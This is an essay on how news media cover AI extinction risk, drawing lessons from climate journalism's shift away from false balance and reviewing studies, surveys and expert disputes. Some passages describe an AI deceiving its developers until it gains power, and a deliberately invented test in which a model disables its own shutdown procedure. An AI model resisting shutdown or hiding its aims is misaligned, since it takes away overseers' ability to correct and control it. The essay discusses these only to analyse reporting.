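*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that attention to extinction distracts from other harms of AI. Governments pass only so many laws each year, funders have limited money, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If preventing extinction becomes a global priority, other work has to give way, such as work on surveillance, biased systems or the effect of AI on jobs. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may also do damage. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if the goal is to prevent a rogue AI, but it could make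 the industry less transparent and help monopolies. Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop, and they compare it to defence against asteroids, which gets a little money because the danger is real but remote.

The comparison assumes that extinction by AI is very unlikely, and people who put the chance at 10 percent won't accept that assumption. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

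In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on ordinary readers. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Each participant read five headlines and opening lines about either extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times to keep the style uniform. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

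| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | February, 3,000 in the US | May, 3,000 in the US and UK | June, 4,800 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
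| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is needed because the three experiments tested 69 hypotheses, and some would seem to succeed by luck. Only the 0.42 fall in May supports the distraction argument, and the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. Participants in June also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

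This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage. Participants can also raise every rating at once, whereas front pages have limited space and parliaments have limited sitting days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about those, so their version of the argument remains untested.

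### The coverage of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune put its reach at more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical OpenAI resignation post in 2024. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either calculated fear marketing or a terrible blunder.

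In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, could testify to what people there believe but had no special knowledge of how a machine would kill everyone. Marcus says the media rarely make that distinction. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeated round percentages and seldom asked for evidence.

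Some editors have the opposite habit. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi in an interview that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether the claims are just marketing. She said this question is becoming a bias of its own. To answer it, she talks to companies, academics, both political parties and independent experts. If many of them agree about a danger, as they do about AI's use in cyberattacks or biological weapons, she concludes it probably isn't hype.

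The news site Zeteo covered Coxon's warning much as journalists once covered climate change, by commissioning an essay from each side. Soares argued that the threat is real, and a day later the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) took the other side in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Weiss-Blatt would presumably call this false balance because it includes Soares, while people who compare AI's critics to climate deniers would say the same about including Marx. An editor can't tell which objection is right without knowing how expert opinion divides.

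## The view that there is no AI consensus to report, and what to report instead

A newspaper that wrote "scientists disagree" about the cause of global warming in 2005 misled its readers. A third group of writers argues that "experts disagree" is accurate when the question is whether AI could kill everyone, and that newspapers have no consensus to report instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued this at length, but they write mainly for policymakers, so a newsroom would need to adjust parts of their argument before using them.

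### Probabilities without a method

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay for their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. They say everyone would want to see the evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI, and that forecasters couldn't supply it if asked.

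Most estimates of risk come from counting similar events. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of other drivers, but no such records exist for extinction by AI. Forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as substitutes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

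Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from a model of how the hazard works. For asteroids, they extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and political decisions, which nobody can model in that way.

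Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put it at 0.38 percent.

Track records can't show who is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two give the same answer 99 times in 100, yet the cautious one would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the cautious one is worse. Narayanan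 and Kapoor have the two predict different events, which raises the number. If both predicted the same events, about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, which is still more than anyone is likely to make.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research. They decline to discuss reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule is reasonable for lawmakers, but newspapers don't restrict anyone's freedom, and a reporter who looked only for reasons to think the danger exaggerated would be slanting the story.

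Their criticism applies most directly to the round percentages that newspapers often print. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, which bewildered experts. A reader who sees "15 percent" in a headline can't know whether it was calculated or was a hunch, and will probably assume it was calculated.

### A disagreement about how technology changes the world

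In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* by Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did and to spread about as gradually. They think its benefits and harms come when people put it to use, which gives companies and governments many chances to catch mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. They argue that nobody would give such a system that much power, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, it would soon be sent back to its designers. One objection is that an AI might deceive its developers by behaving well until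 it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can test for.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects something very different. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. If that happened, tests designed by people might not catch a system that was hiding its aims.

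Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like this one are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than about the technology itself. The forecasting tournament gives this view some support, since few participants changed their minds even though they had a financial incentive to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that expert consensus on AI risks "is unlikely".

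If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the climate precedent fails in an important way, because better evidence did lead climate scientists to agree. But they aren't entirely consistent about whether evidence could do the same for AI. They call a catastrophe caused by AI's own behaviour a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. If research can settle the question for AI too, then part of the dispute is about facts, and experts may eventually agree on it.

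They also warn that a position halfway between the two camps, the compromise reporters tend to favour, may make no sense here. In their newsletter, since renamed AI as Normal Technology, they explain that the two outlooks rest on different accounts of how technology causes change, so a mix of them may be contradictory.

It would also be wrong for a reporter to introduce Narayanan and Kapoor simply as sceptics of AI risk. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they accept that people will misuse AI and that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from cyberattacks. They would rather strengthen those defences than restrict AI companies.

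### Why weak estimates don't show that the danger is small

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor accepts that the numbers are poor. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that people who are sufficiently uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety. They compare doing so to a mistake from early March 2020, when some people could see that the coronavirus was spreading fast enough to cause a pandemic. Others pointed out, correctly, that this relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well in other countries as in China, but the pandemic still came.

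Alexander had already named the error of treating uncertainty as safety in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post about the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen thought the effects of AI were too unpredictable to justify worrying about extinction. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to earth. The lack of past cases to go by would not comfort anyone.

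The reply also weakens the distinction between speculative and non-speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite nuclear war as a non-speculative risk. But Alexander and colleagues point out that a quarter of forecasters on one prediction site put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. They add that some of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor consider more pressing are speculative too, since nobody is sure that AI will damage social trust.

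The reply is correct, but it proves less than its examples suggest. Everyone would agree that the starship was there, but the two camps disagree about whether anything comparable is coming. Alexander and colleagues concede that they could have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the danger turned out to be negligible. But they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader of the 2024 essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable.

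The lack of a reliable estimate is worth reporting, as long as journalists don't present it as good news.

### From balance to weight of evidence

Sharon Dunwoody, who had studied in the 1990s why reporters fall back on balance, proposed an alternative in her December 2005 essay for Nieman Reports, *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*. She defended balance as a reasonable way for reporters to cope with claims they can't check, but its effect on readers troubled her. Reporters who quote both sides mean that the truth is somewhere in the story, but people who read such stories in experiments concluded that nobody knows what is true.

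Dunwoody wanted reporters to keep quoting people accurately and including more than one view, but also to say where most of the evidence and expert opinion lay at the time. Her model was an article in *Science* by Richard Kerr on whether melting ice could shut down the Atlantic currents that help keep Europe warm. Kerr included scientists who still considered this a major worry, but made clear that most specialists expected the currents to slow but not collapse. The IPCC has since become less confident that they won't collapse, so a reporter following Dunwoody's advice today would have to write the story differently.

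In *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism* (2014), Dunwoody explained that reporters only have to find out which claim has the most support among the scientists qualified to vet it, and needn't evaluate the evidence themselves. She and a colleague renamed this "weight-of-experts" reporting in 2017, according to a 2021 tip sheet from The Journalist's Resource. They kept the older name, "weight-of-evidence", for stories that also describe the evidence behind the experts' opinions. Some environmental journalists use "weight-of-evidence" more loosely, for coverage that gives sceptics hardly any space, which is closer to consensus reporting.

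Dunwoody's distinction matters a great deal for AI, though it hardly matters when experts agree. A reporter who asks where experts stand on human extinction will find them divided and may end up writing the old two-sided story. To tell readers more, the reporter has to describe the evidence.

### Treating different claims differently

Kerr's article dealt with a single question, but most news stories contain several. In 2005 the science journalist John Fleck noted on his blog, Inkstain, that Boykoff and Boykoff had overlooked this in their study of climate coverage. Their opening example was a December 2002 Washington Post story in which Bush administration officials cited uncertainties about the causes and effects of global warming and urged caution about long-term commitments that might hurt the economy. Fleck pointed out that the officials were speaking at a policy conference and giving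 their reasons for a policy. The IPCC informs governments about the science but doesn't tell them they must act immediately, so quoting people who wanted to wait wasn't false balance.

A reader who taught the study to students agreed that the Boykoffs had confused science with policy, but replied that the Post had left a misleading statement about the science uncorrected. The Post was right to report that the administration wanted to wait, but it should have added what the IPCC had concluded about the cause. Max Boykoff later moved towards Fleck's position. In a 2008 passage that Fleck quoted on Inkstain, Boykoff wrote that the media shouldn't treat all aspects of climate change equally, because scientists agree strongly about some of them and have worthwhile arguments about others.

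Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, found the opposite fault in later coverage. He wrote *The Trouble With Climate Emergency Journalism* (2019) in response to Covering Climate Now, a campaign whose organisers wanted journalists to rouse the public to action. Studies of hundreds of news stories had found that reporters often left out scientists' caveats, the differences between climate models, and the IPCC's calibrated terms for probability, such as "likely". The reporters also dwelt on the worst scenarios. They could be confident that people were warming the planet, but many wrote about forecasts with more confidence than the science supported.

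Nisbet compares two ways of covering a 2015 study in which James Hansen and 16 co-authors warned that the polar ice sheets might melt much faster than expected and flood coastal cities within a few decades. Hansen publicised the study before peer review, hoping to influence the Paris climate talks. The Daily Beast presented it as a blockbuster. Several large news organisations, including the Associated Press and the BBC, chose not to cover it. Andrew Revkin, by then writing a blog for the New York Times, reported the warning, explained what Hansen hoped to achieve and published responses from leading climatologists, many of whom criticised his assumptions.

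Revkin's approach was the best of the three. Hansen's record justified reporting his new warning but not hiding other specialists' doubts about it. Revkin thinks of expert opinion as a set of curves, one for each question. The curve is narrow on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet and much wider on how fast the seas will rise or whether a particular policy will work.

These ideas add to Dunwoody's proposal and turn it into a method:

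1. Split the story into separate claims, and keep what has happened apart from what might happen and what anyone should do about it.
2. For each claim, find out what evidence supports it and how many qualified experts accept it.
3. Tell readers both, using numbers where there are any.
4. Give dissent room in proportion to its support on that claim, and say how common it is.

The Journalist's Resource suggests looking for expert opinion in surveys, research reviews and statements by scientific organisations, and being careful with studies that haven't been peer-reviewed. It is less helpful on the word "consensus", which one of its experts says can mean anything from near-unanimity to a simple majority. If a simple majority is enough, the slight majority who took extinction seriously in the 2024 survey of AI researchers would count as a consensus. Reporters would do better to give the percentage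 of researchers who held that view than to call it a consensus.

Splitting AI stories into separate claims reveals more agreement than the argument about extinction suggests. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. All five think that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations. They expect AI systems to go on misbehaving in ways that tests often miss, and they don't want current systems to have independent control of anything critical. They disagree about what happens as AI becomes more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards to help even without alignment, while their three co-authors expect those safeguards to fail. Five people don't represent a whole field, but their agreement is more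 informative because they come from opposing camps.

### One story written three ways

Suppose an AI company gives a model some routine tasks and, partway through, tells it to allow itself to be shut down. The company reports that in 7 of 100 runs the model disabled the shutdown procedure and carried on working. This example is invented, and so are the quotations. A debate-style story might begin like this:

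> In a laboratory test, an AI system stopped researchers from switching it off, raising fears that people could lose control of the technology. "This is exactly what we have been warning about," one safety researcher said. Another computer scientist called the test a publicity stunt.

Readers learn that something worrying happened and that somebody objects, but not what the objection is. The second scientist may accept that the model didn't follow its instructions and deny only that this matters, yet the story makes the result sound doubtful. It also leaves out the 93 runs in which the model followed its instructions, and how many experts agree with either speaker.

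An editor who wanted to copy the later climate coverage might prefer this:

> Experts have warned for years that AI could escape human control, and now a model has disabled its own shutdown procedure in a test. The result adds to the evidence that AI threatens human survival. A minority of researchers still play down the danger.

This version conveys that many serious people are worried, which the debate-style story reduced to one quotation. But it uses a finding few would dispute to support a conclusion many experts reject, and it calls the doubters a minority without any basis. An editor with the opposite sympathies could write just as confidently that most experts think the test means nothing. By 2007, an editor who reversed the majority view on the cause of global warming in this way would have been contradicting the IPCC.

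A weight-of-evidence story could say:

> An AI developer says one of its models disabled its own shutdown procedure in 7 of 100 tests, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Nobody outside the company has repeated the result, but researchers on both sides of the argument over AI's dangers accept that current models sometimes misbehave. They disagree about whether more capable systems could escape human control, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely that is.

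Readers can now see which part of the story is well supported and which part is disputed. A reporter with room for quotations could fairly give the two sides similar space on whether AI could escape control, because experts are divided about that. Giving them similar space on whether the model disobeyed would be unfair unless someone had a specific reason to doubt the company's report.

This version is harder to turn into a headline, and it doesn't tell readers how worried they should be. Its last clause favors Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though a forecaster might answer that even a rough probability is clearer than a word such as "possible". A hurried reader could mistake the lack of an estimate for reassurance, so a longer article should say plainly that it isn't.

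### What the method asks of reporters

Balance was meant to spare reporters from judging evidence, but weight-of-evidence reporting requires them to do some of that again. Even if they only report where experts stand, they must decide who counts as an expert. In the forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more trust in the superforecasters, if they had to trust anyone, because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. Two careful reporters could therefore describe the weight of opinion quite differently, depending on whom they interviewed.

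Describing the evidence takes further judgement. The reporter on the shutdown story had to recognise that a company's own test needs a caveat, and that an AI disobeying in a laboratory is not the same as people losing control of AI. A general reporter with an hour to write might miss either point. Readers may also resent the reporter's judgement. Dunwoody warned in 2005 that audiences react badly when a journalist declares one position truer than another.

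Reporters can leave some of the judging to their readers. The American Scholar's *What's Wrong (and Right) with Science Journalism* recommends that reporters include enough information for readers to judge the strength of a claim, and explain how the news fits with what people already know. In the shutdown story, reporters would give the number of runs, the wording of the instruction and the results of any similar tests.

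Reporters can also ask the same questions of both experts they already planned to quote. For example, they could ask whether the model disobeyed, whether it would do so in ordinary use, and whether that makes a catastrophe more likely. If the experts disagree only on the last question, the reporter can quote both views on it and say that they agree on the other two.

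## What counts of news coverage show, for climate and for AI

People who complain about false balance usually cite a few bad articles, and those who disagree can cite good ones. Researchers try to get better evidence through content analysis. They choose outlets and a period, collect every item that contains certain search terms, and draw a sample. They write a codebook, a set of rules for sorting items into a few categories, and at least two people apply it separately to the same items. If these coders mostly agree, the researchers sort the whole sample and count the items in each category.

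Coders can agree often even when their rules are poor. If nine in ten articles belong in one of two categories, two people sorting at random in those proportions would agree 82 percent of the time. Careful studies therefore also report a figure such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

### Four American newspapers, 1988 to 2002

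The best-known count of climate news is by Boykoff and Boykoff. They searched the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post for "global warming", left out editorials, columns and letters, and found 3,543 news articles. They sampled roughly every sixth article, 636 in all. Only 340 of those dealt with whether people were causing the warming, so the finding that about half of coverage was balanced applies only to those 340.

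| How the article treated the human role in warming | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Gave only the view that people contribute | 5.9% |
| Gave both views but emphasised the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Gave both views roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubts about the human contribution | 6.2% |

Boykoff and Boykoff considered the second category closest to the science. An article could quote a sceptic and still count as accurate if it made clear which view the evidence supported.

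The share of balanced articles did not differ significantly from the state of scientific opinion in 1988 or 1989, but it did in every year from 1990 to 2002. In coverage of what to do about warming, 78 percent of 367 articles gave similar attention to urgent, mandatory measures and to cautious, voluntary ones. That figure is weaker evidence of bias, because the choice between those measures was partly political.

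### The evening news, 1995 to 2004

Television coverage was worse. In *Lost in translation*, Boykoff (2007) applied nearly the same categories to the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC and to three CNN programmes. Of 143 segments, 70 percent were balanced, 28 percent presented the human contribution as significant and 2 percent presented it as negligible. The balanced share was highest on CBS, at 86 percent, and lowest on NBC, at 58 percent.

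Boykoff started his television sample in 1995 because he thought the scientific consensus had emerged clearly that year. Most of the segments therefore aired after the IPCC had found a "discernible human influence" on climate, which makes the television result more convincing than the newspaper one.

The yearly figures show no improvement. The networks' balanced share was 72 percent in 1997, 58 percent in 2001 and 66 percent in 2004, but with only 115 segments over ten years, a few broadcasts could change a year's figure substantially. Small samples also affect the significance tests. The 66 percent for 1995 did not differ significantly from the scientific consensus, while the 58 percent for 2001 did. These tests measure how sure researchers can be that a gap exists, which depends partly on the number of segments, so they are a poor way to rank the years from best to worst.

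Coders judged emphasis from the wording, the labels given to the people quoted, the tone and the order of the material, without timing the speakers. The second coder was Boykoff's brother Jules, his co-author on the newspaper study, and the two agreed on about 94 percent of the test segments. That is good agreement, since chance would have produced about 57 percent. However, two people who developed the categories together are more likely to agree than two who didn't.

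Fox News is missing because its segments weren't available. In 2004 it had 55 percent of the audience for evening cable news, but the three broadcast networks together had about eleven times as many viewers as all of cable.

### How far balance declined

By the time these studies were widely known, the pattern they described was disappearing from newspapers. Boykoff (2007), in *Flogging a dead norm*, compared American and British papers from 2003 to 2006. The American papers diverged significantly from the science in 2003 and 2004 but less after that, and the British papers never diverged much. Brüggemann and Engesser (2017), in *Beyond false balance*, report from the same research that the share of balanced coverage in American papers fell from more than a third in 2003 to about 3 percent in 2006. DeSmog's *Clumsy Media Bias Dwindling, But U.S. Still Behind the U.K* (2007) puts the British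 share at 1.67 percent in 2003.

Like American reporters, British reporters learn to quote both sides and work to deadlines. If they had largely avoided false balance by 2003, the norm of balance can't fully explain why American reporters hadn't. American politics was more divided over climate, and DeSmog notes that Boykoff also pointed to think tanks funded by energy companies.

The largest of these counts covers 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, sampled 4,856 items published between 2005 and 2019 and set aside 2,194 that took no discernible view on what causes climate change. Of the 2,662 left, 90 percent represented the science accurately, 5.6 percent were balanced and 4.2 percent denied or minimised the human role. Pairs of coders reached an alpha of 0.81,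 which is respectable for such judgements.

| Count | News examined | Balanced on the cause of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Boykoff and Boykoff | 4 US newspapers, 1988–2002 | 53% |
| Boykoff, television | 3 US networks and CNN, 1995–2004 | 70% |
| Boykoff, newspapers | US newspapers, 2003 and 2006 | over a third, then about 3% |
| Brüggemann and Engesser | Leading outlets in 5 countries, 2011–2012 | almost none |
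| McAllister and colleagues | 17 newspapers in 5 countries, 2005–2019 | 5.6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain, but balanced coverage clearly became less common. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, and a fifth of their relevant items came from the Guardian and its sister paper the Observer, which were among the most accurate. Leaving those two out lowers the accurate share only to about 89 percent. The New York Times and the Washington Post appear in both the first count and the last, and in the last only 6.9 percent of the Times's items and 3.9 percent of the Post's were balanced.

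McAllister and colleagues use the label "accurate" generously, though. One of their printed examples is a New York Times item about a senator's plan for a bill to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The quoted passage takes the human cause of climate change for granted and doesn't explain it. An example of false balance, also from the Times, concerns a campaign against the head of a coal company and includes a sceptical scientist calling the big environmental groups "ideologues". A different team might have classified that item as a political story. Such cases are unavoidable, and they are a reason not to read much into a difference of two or three percentage points.

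Researchers were slow to notice the change. McAllister and colleagues found that other scholars had cited the 2004 newspaper study 808 times since 2016, often as evidence that false balance was still a problem. Anyone who uses climate coverage as a warning to journalists covering AI should therefore say that false balance was common in leading American newspapers from 1990 until about 2004 and rare by 2006.

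### Where doubt lasted

The decline wasn't steady. Late in 2009 hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and bloggers presented them as proof of misconduct. Soon afterwards a UN summit in Copenhagen ended in disappointment. In 2010 the accurate share in the count by McAllister and colleagues fell to 82 percent, the lowest of the fifteen years, and nearly 10 percent of items were balanced. By 2015 the accurate share had risen to 96 percent.

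Some newspapers lagged well behind. About 71 percent of relevant items were accurate in Canada's National Post and in Australia's Daily Telegraph and Sunday Telegraph, and 73 percent in Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday. All are conservative papers, though the gaps are significant only by a lenient statistical test. In the National Post and the Mail, items that dismissed the human role in climate change were about twice as common as balanced ones, so balance wasn't the main fault there.

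A single writer could produce much of the coverage that challenged climate science. Brüggemann and Engesser found 77 British articles from 2011 and 2012 that challenged the field's basic findings, and Christopher Booker, a Daily Telegraph columnist, wrote 48 percent of them. They found no such challenges in the Indian outlets they studied. They also describe research by Painter and Ashe that found as many doubting articles in left-leaning newspapers as in right-leaning ones across six countries. The right-leaning papers printed the doubts as their own commentary, while the left-leaning papers quoted other people expressing them.

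Later counts suggest that doubt about the science has become scarce in some places but not everywhere. BusinessGreen's *Multi-country media analysis shows scepticism of the basic science is dying out* describes a study by Oxford researchers of how 30 television news programmes in five countries covered an IPCC report. Reporters are most likely to report a consensus when an IPCC report is released, so this is an easy test. Fact-checkers at Science Feedback monitored 18 French television and radio channels throughout 2025 and counted 13 cases of climate misinformation a week. Their automatic detector catches a little over 80 percent of cases, so the true number is probably higher.

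In British newspapers, the argument about climate change has moved from the science to policy. In 2025, right-leaning papers rejected climate action in 81 percent of their editorials on the subject, according to Press Gazette's *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025*. Their support had peaked at 81 percent five years earlier. Carbon Brief's *UK newspaper editorial opposition to climate action overtakes support for first time* found that none of the hostile editorials in 2025 questioned the existence of climate change or the science behind it. They attacked the measures instead, so a count of false balance about the cause of climate change would include none of them.

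Robin Lustig, a former BBC presenter, wants the BBC to avoid repeating its old mistake when it reports on proposed solutions. He is quoted in *Climate science scepticism disappearing from UK newspapers*, a release from the British energy and climate think tank ECIU. A coder would struggle to check whether the BBC had taken his advice. Coders can use the IPCC's finding on the cause of warming to judge which articles about the cause are accurate, but they have no comparable finding on how quickly a country should replace its gas boilers.

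### Quoting sceptics to dismiss them

Climate sceptics continued to appear in the news after journalists had stopped presenting scientists as evenly divided. Studies that Brüggemann and Engesser cite found sceptics in one in five British newspaper articles on climate change between 2007 and 2011, and in almost a third of articles in the American press. To find out why, Brüggemann and Engesser coded 936 articles from Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States and surveyed 62 of the journalists who had written them.

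They looked for challenges to four claims: that the earth is warming, that people are the main cause, that the effects will be harmful, and that emissions must fall. Articles challenged each claim only 2 to 4 percent of the time. But almost one article in five mentioned or quoted someone who disputed them, more than quoted the IPCC. In over 69 percent of those articles, the journalist portrayed the sceptic negatively, for instance by pointing out a lack of expertise in climate science.

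Brüggemann and Engesser call this "dismissive quotation". In one of their examples, a Guardian blog post quotes a Conservative politician who was one of only three members of parliament to vote against a climate law and who calls himself "the token denialist". A computer search for sceptics' names would count that post as giving them a platform. But journalists who sympathised with the sceptics tended to make the sceptics' arguments in their own words without mentioning the sceptics, so the same search would miss their articles.

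The survey helps explain the pattern. Journalists' own views of climate science closely matched the slant of their articles, but their views on whether sceptics deserved an equal voice made no significant difference to how often they quoted sceptics. Brüggemann and Engesser conclude that journalists had moved from balance to interpretation, telling readers what to make of the people they quoted.

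Their method may overstate how complete that change was. They began with writers who had published at least two articles focused on climate change, which favours specialists. General reporters who cover the subject once a year have the least time to check a claim, so they are the most likely to fall back on giving both sides equal weight.

### Accurate coverage that leaves out the consensus

A newspaper can stop presenting climate science as a dispute without telling its readers how much scientists agree. Brüggemann and Engesser found that articles often didn't state the main scientific claims. In a much larger study, published in 2020 and described by The Journalist's Resource, the political scientist Eric Merkley examined nearly 300,000 articles and transcripts, going back to 1980, from American newspapers, broadcast and cable networks and the Associated Press. They covered ten scientific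 and economic issues on which experts clearly agree, but only a tiny portion of the coverage mentioned the agreement.

The counts show climate journalists giving up false balance, but provide much less evidence that they took up consensus reporting, if that means regularly telling readers what most experts have concluded. The difference matters for anyone who wants AI coverage to follow the climate example.

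Counting finished articles also leaves out the choice of what to write about. McAllister and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wetts of which climate change press releases were covered in the New York Times, USA Today and the Wall Street Journal. Those opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage as those calling for it. Even if every resulting article was accurate about the science, the selection would still have favoured one side. Wetts's result doesn't show why editors chose as they did. Opposition may have seemed more surprising, or come from organisations that reporters already considered important.

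### What researchers have counted in AI news

The available counts of AI news mostly cover its subjects, tone and the people it quotes. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured which risks appeared in English-language online news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They managed to download 31,252 articles and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out those that reported effects of AI and summarise the harms. The model found harms in 12,385 articles and sorted each harm into one of seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT.

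The researchers classified 300 harms themselves to check the model's sorting. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong ones. An article could report several kinds of harm, so each country's shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Kind of risk | Lowest share of articles | Highest share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 25.1% (Israel) | 44.6% (South Africa) |
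| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 31.1% (United States) | 38.6% (Australia) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 15.5% (India) | 25.9% (Israel) |
| Misinformation | 15.4% (Israel) | 21.9% (Australia) |

Present and near-term harms clearly get plenty of attention, which counts against the claim that talk of extinction has pushed them out of the news. But the study has no category for catastrophic AI risk, so it can't show how much attention that risk gets. AI help with biological weapons falls under malicious use. Extinction and loss of control fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots that have flimsy safeguards. That category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles. When Allaham and colleagues read American examples from it, they found left-leaning outlets writing about unreliable products and right-leaning outlets writing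 about the annihilation of humankind.

Politics also affected which risks American outlets covered. Malicious use appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets, some of which worried that governments would use AI to spread left-wing ideas. Left-leaning outlets also covered malicious use, but they worried about AI spreading far-right ideas.

Allaham and colleagues could download fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified for their sample, partly because many were behind paywalls. The sample also ends almost two years before the burst of coverage about extinction risk in September 2026.

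The figures on who gets quoted are older. Nielsen's May 2024 essay, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study of British news by the Reuters Institute, which he directed. Nearly 60 percent of articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada also found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies found that most described AI coverage as largely positive and focused on economics.

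Nielsen's evidence seems to contradict Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thinks the media favour panic, and he mentions her work as an exception to the general pattern. Both may be right, because they describe different articles. Nielsen's averages include every report of a new product, while Weiss-Blatt is concerned with stories about extinction. Most of the studies he cites also predate the surge of interest in generative AI. Early research on British headlines about generative AI found that they swung between promises that it would solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

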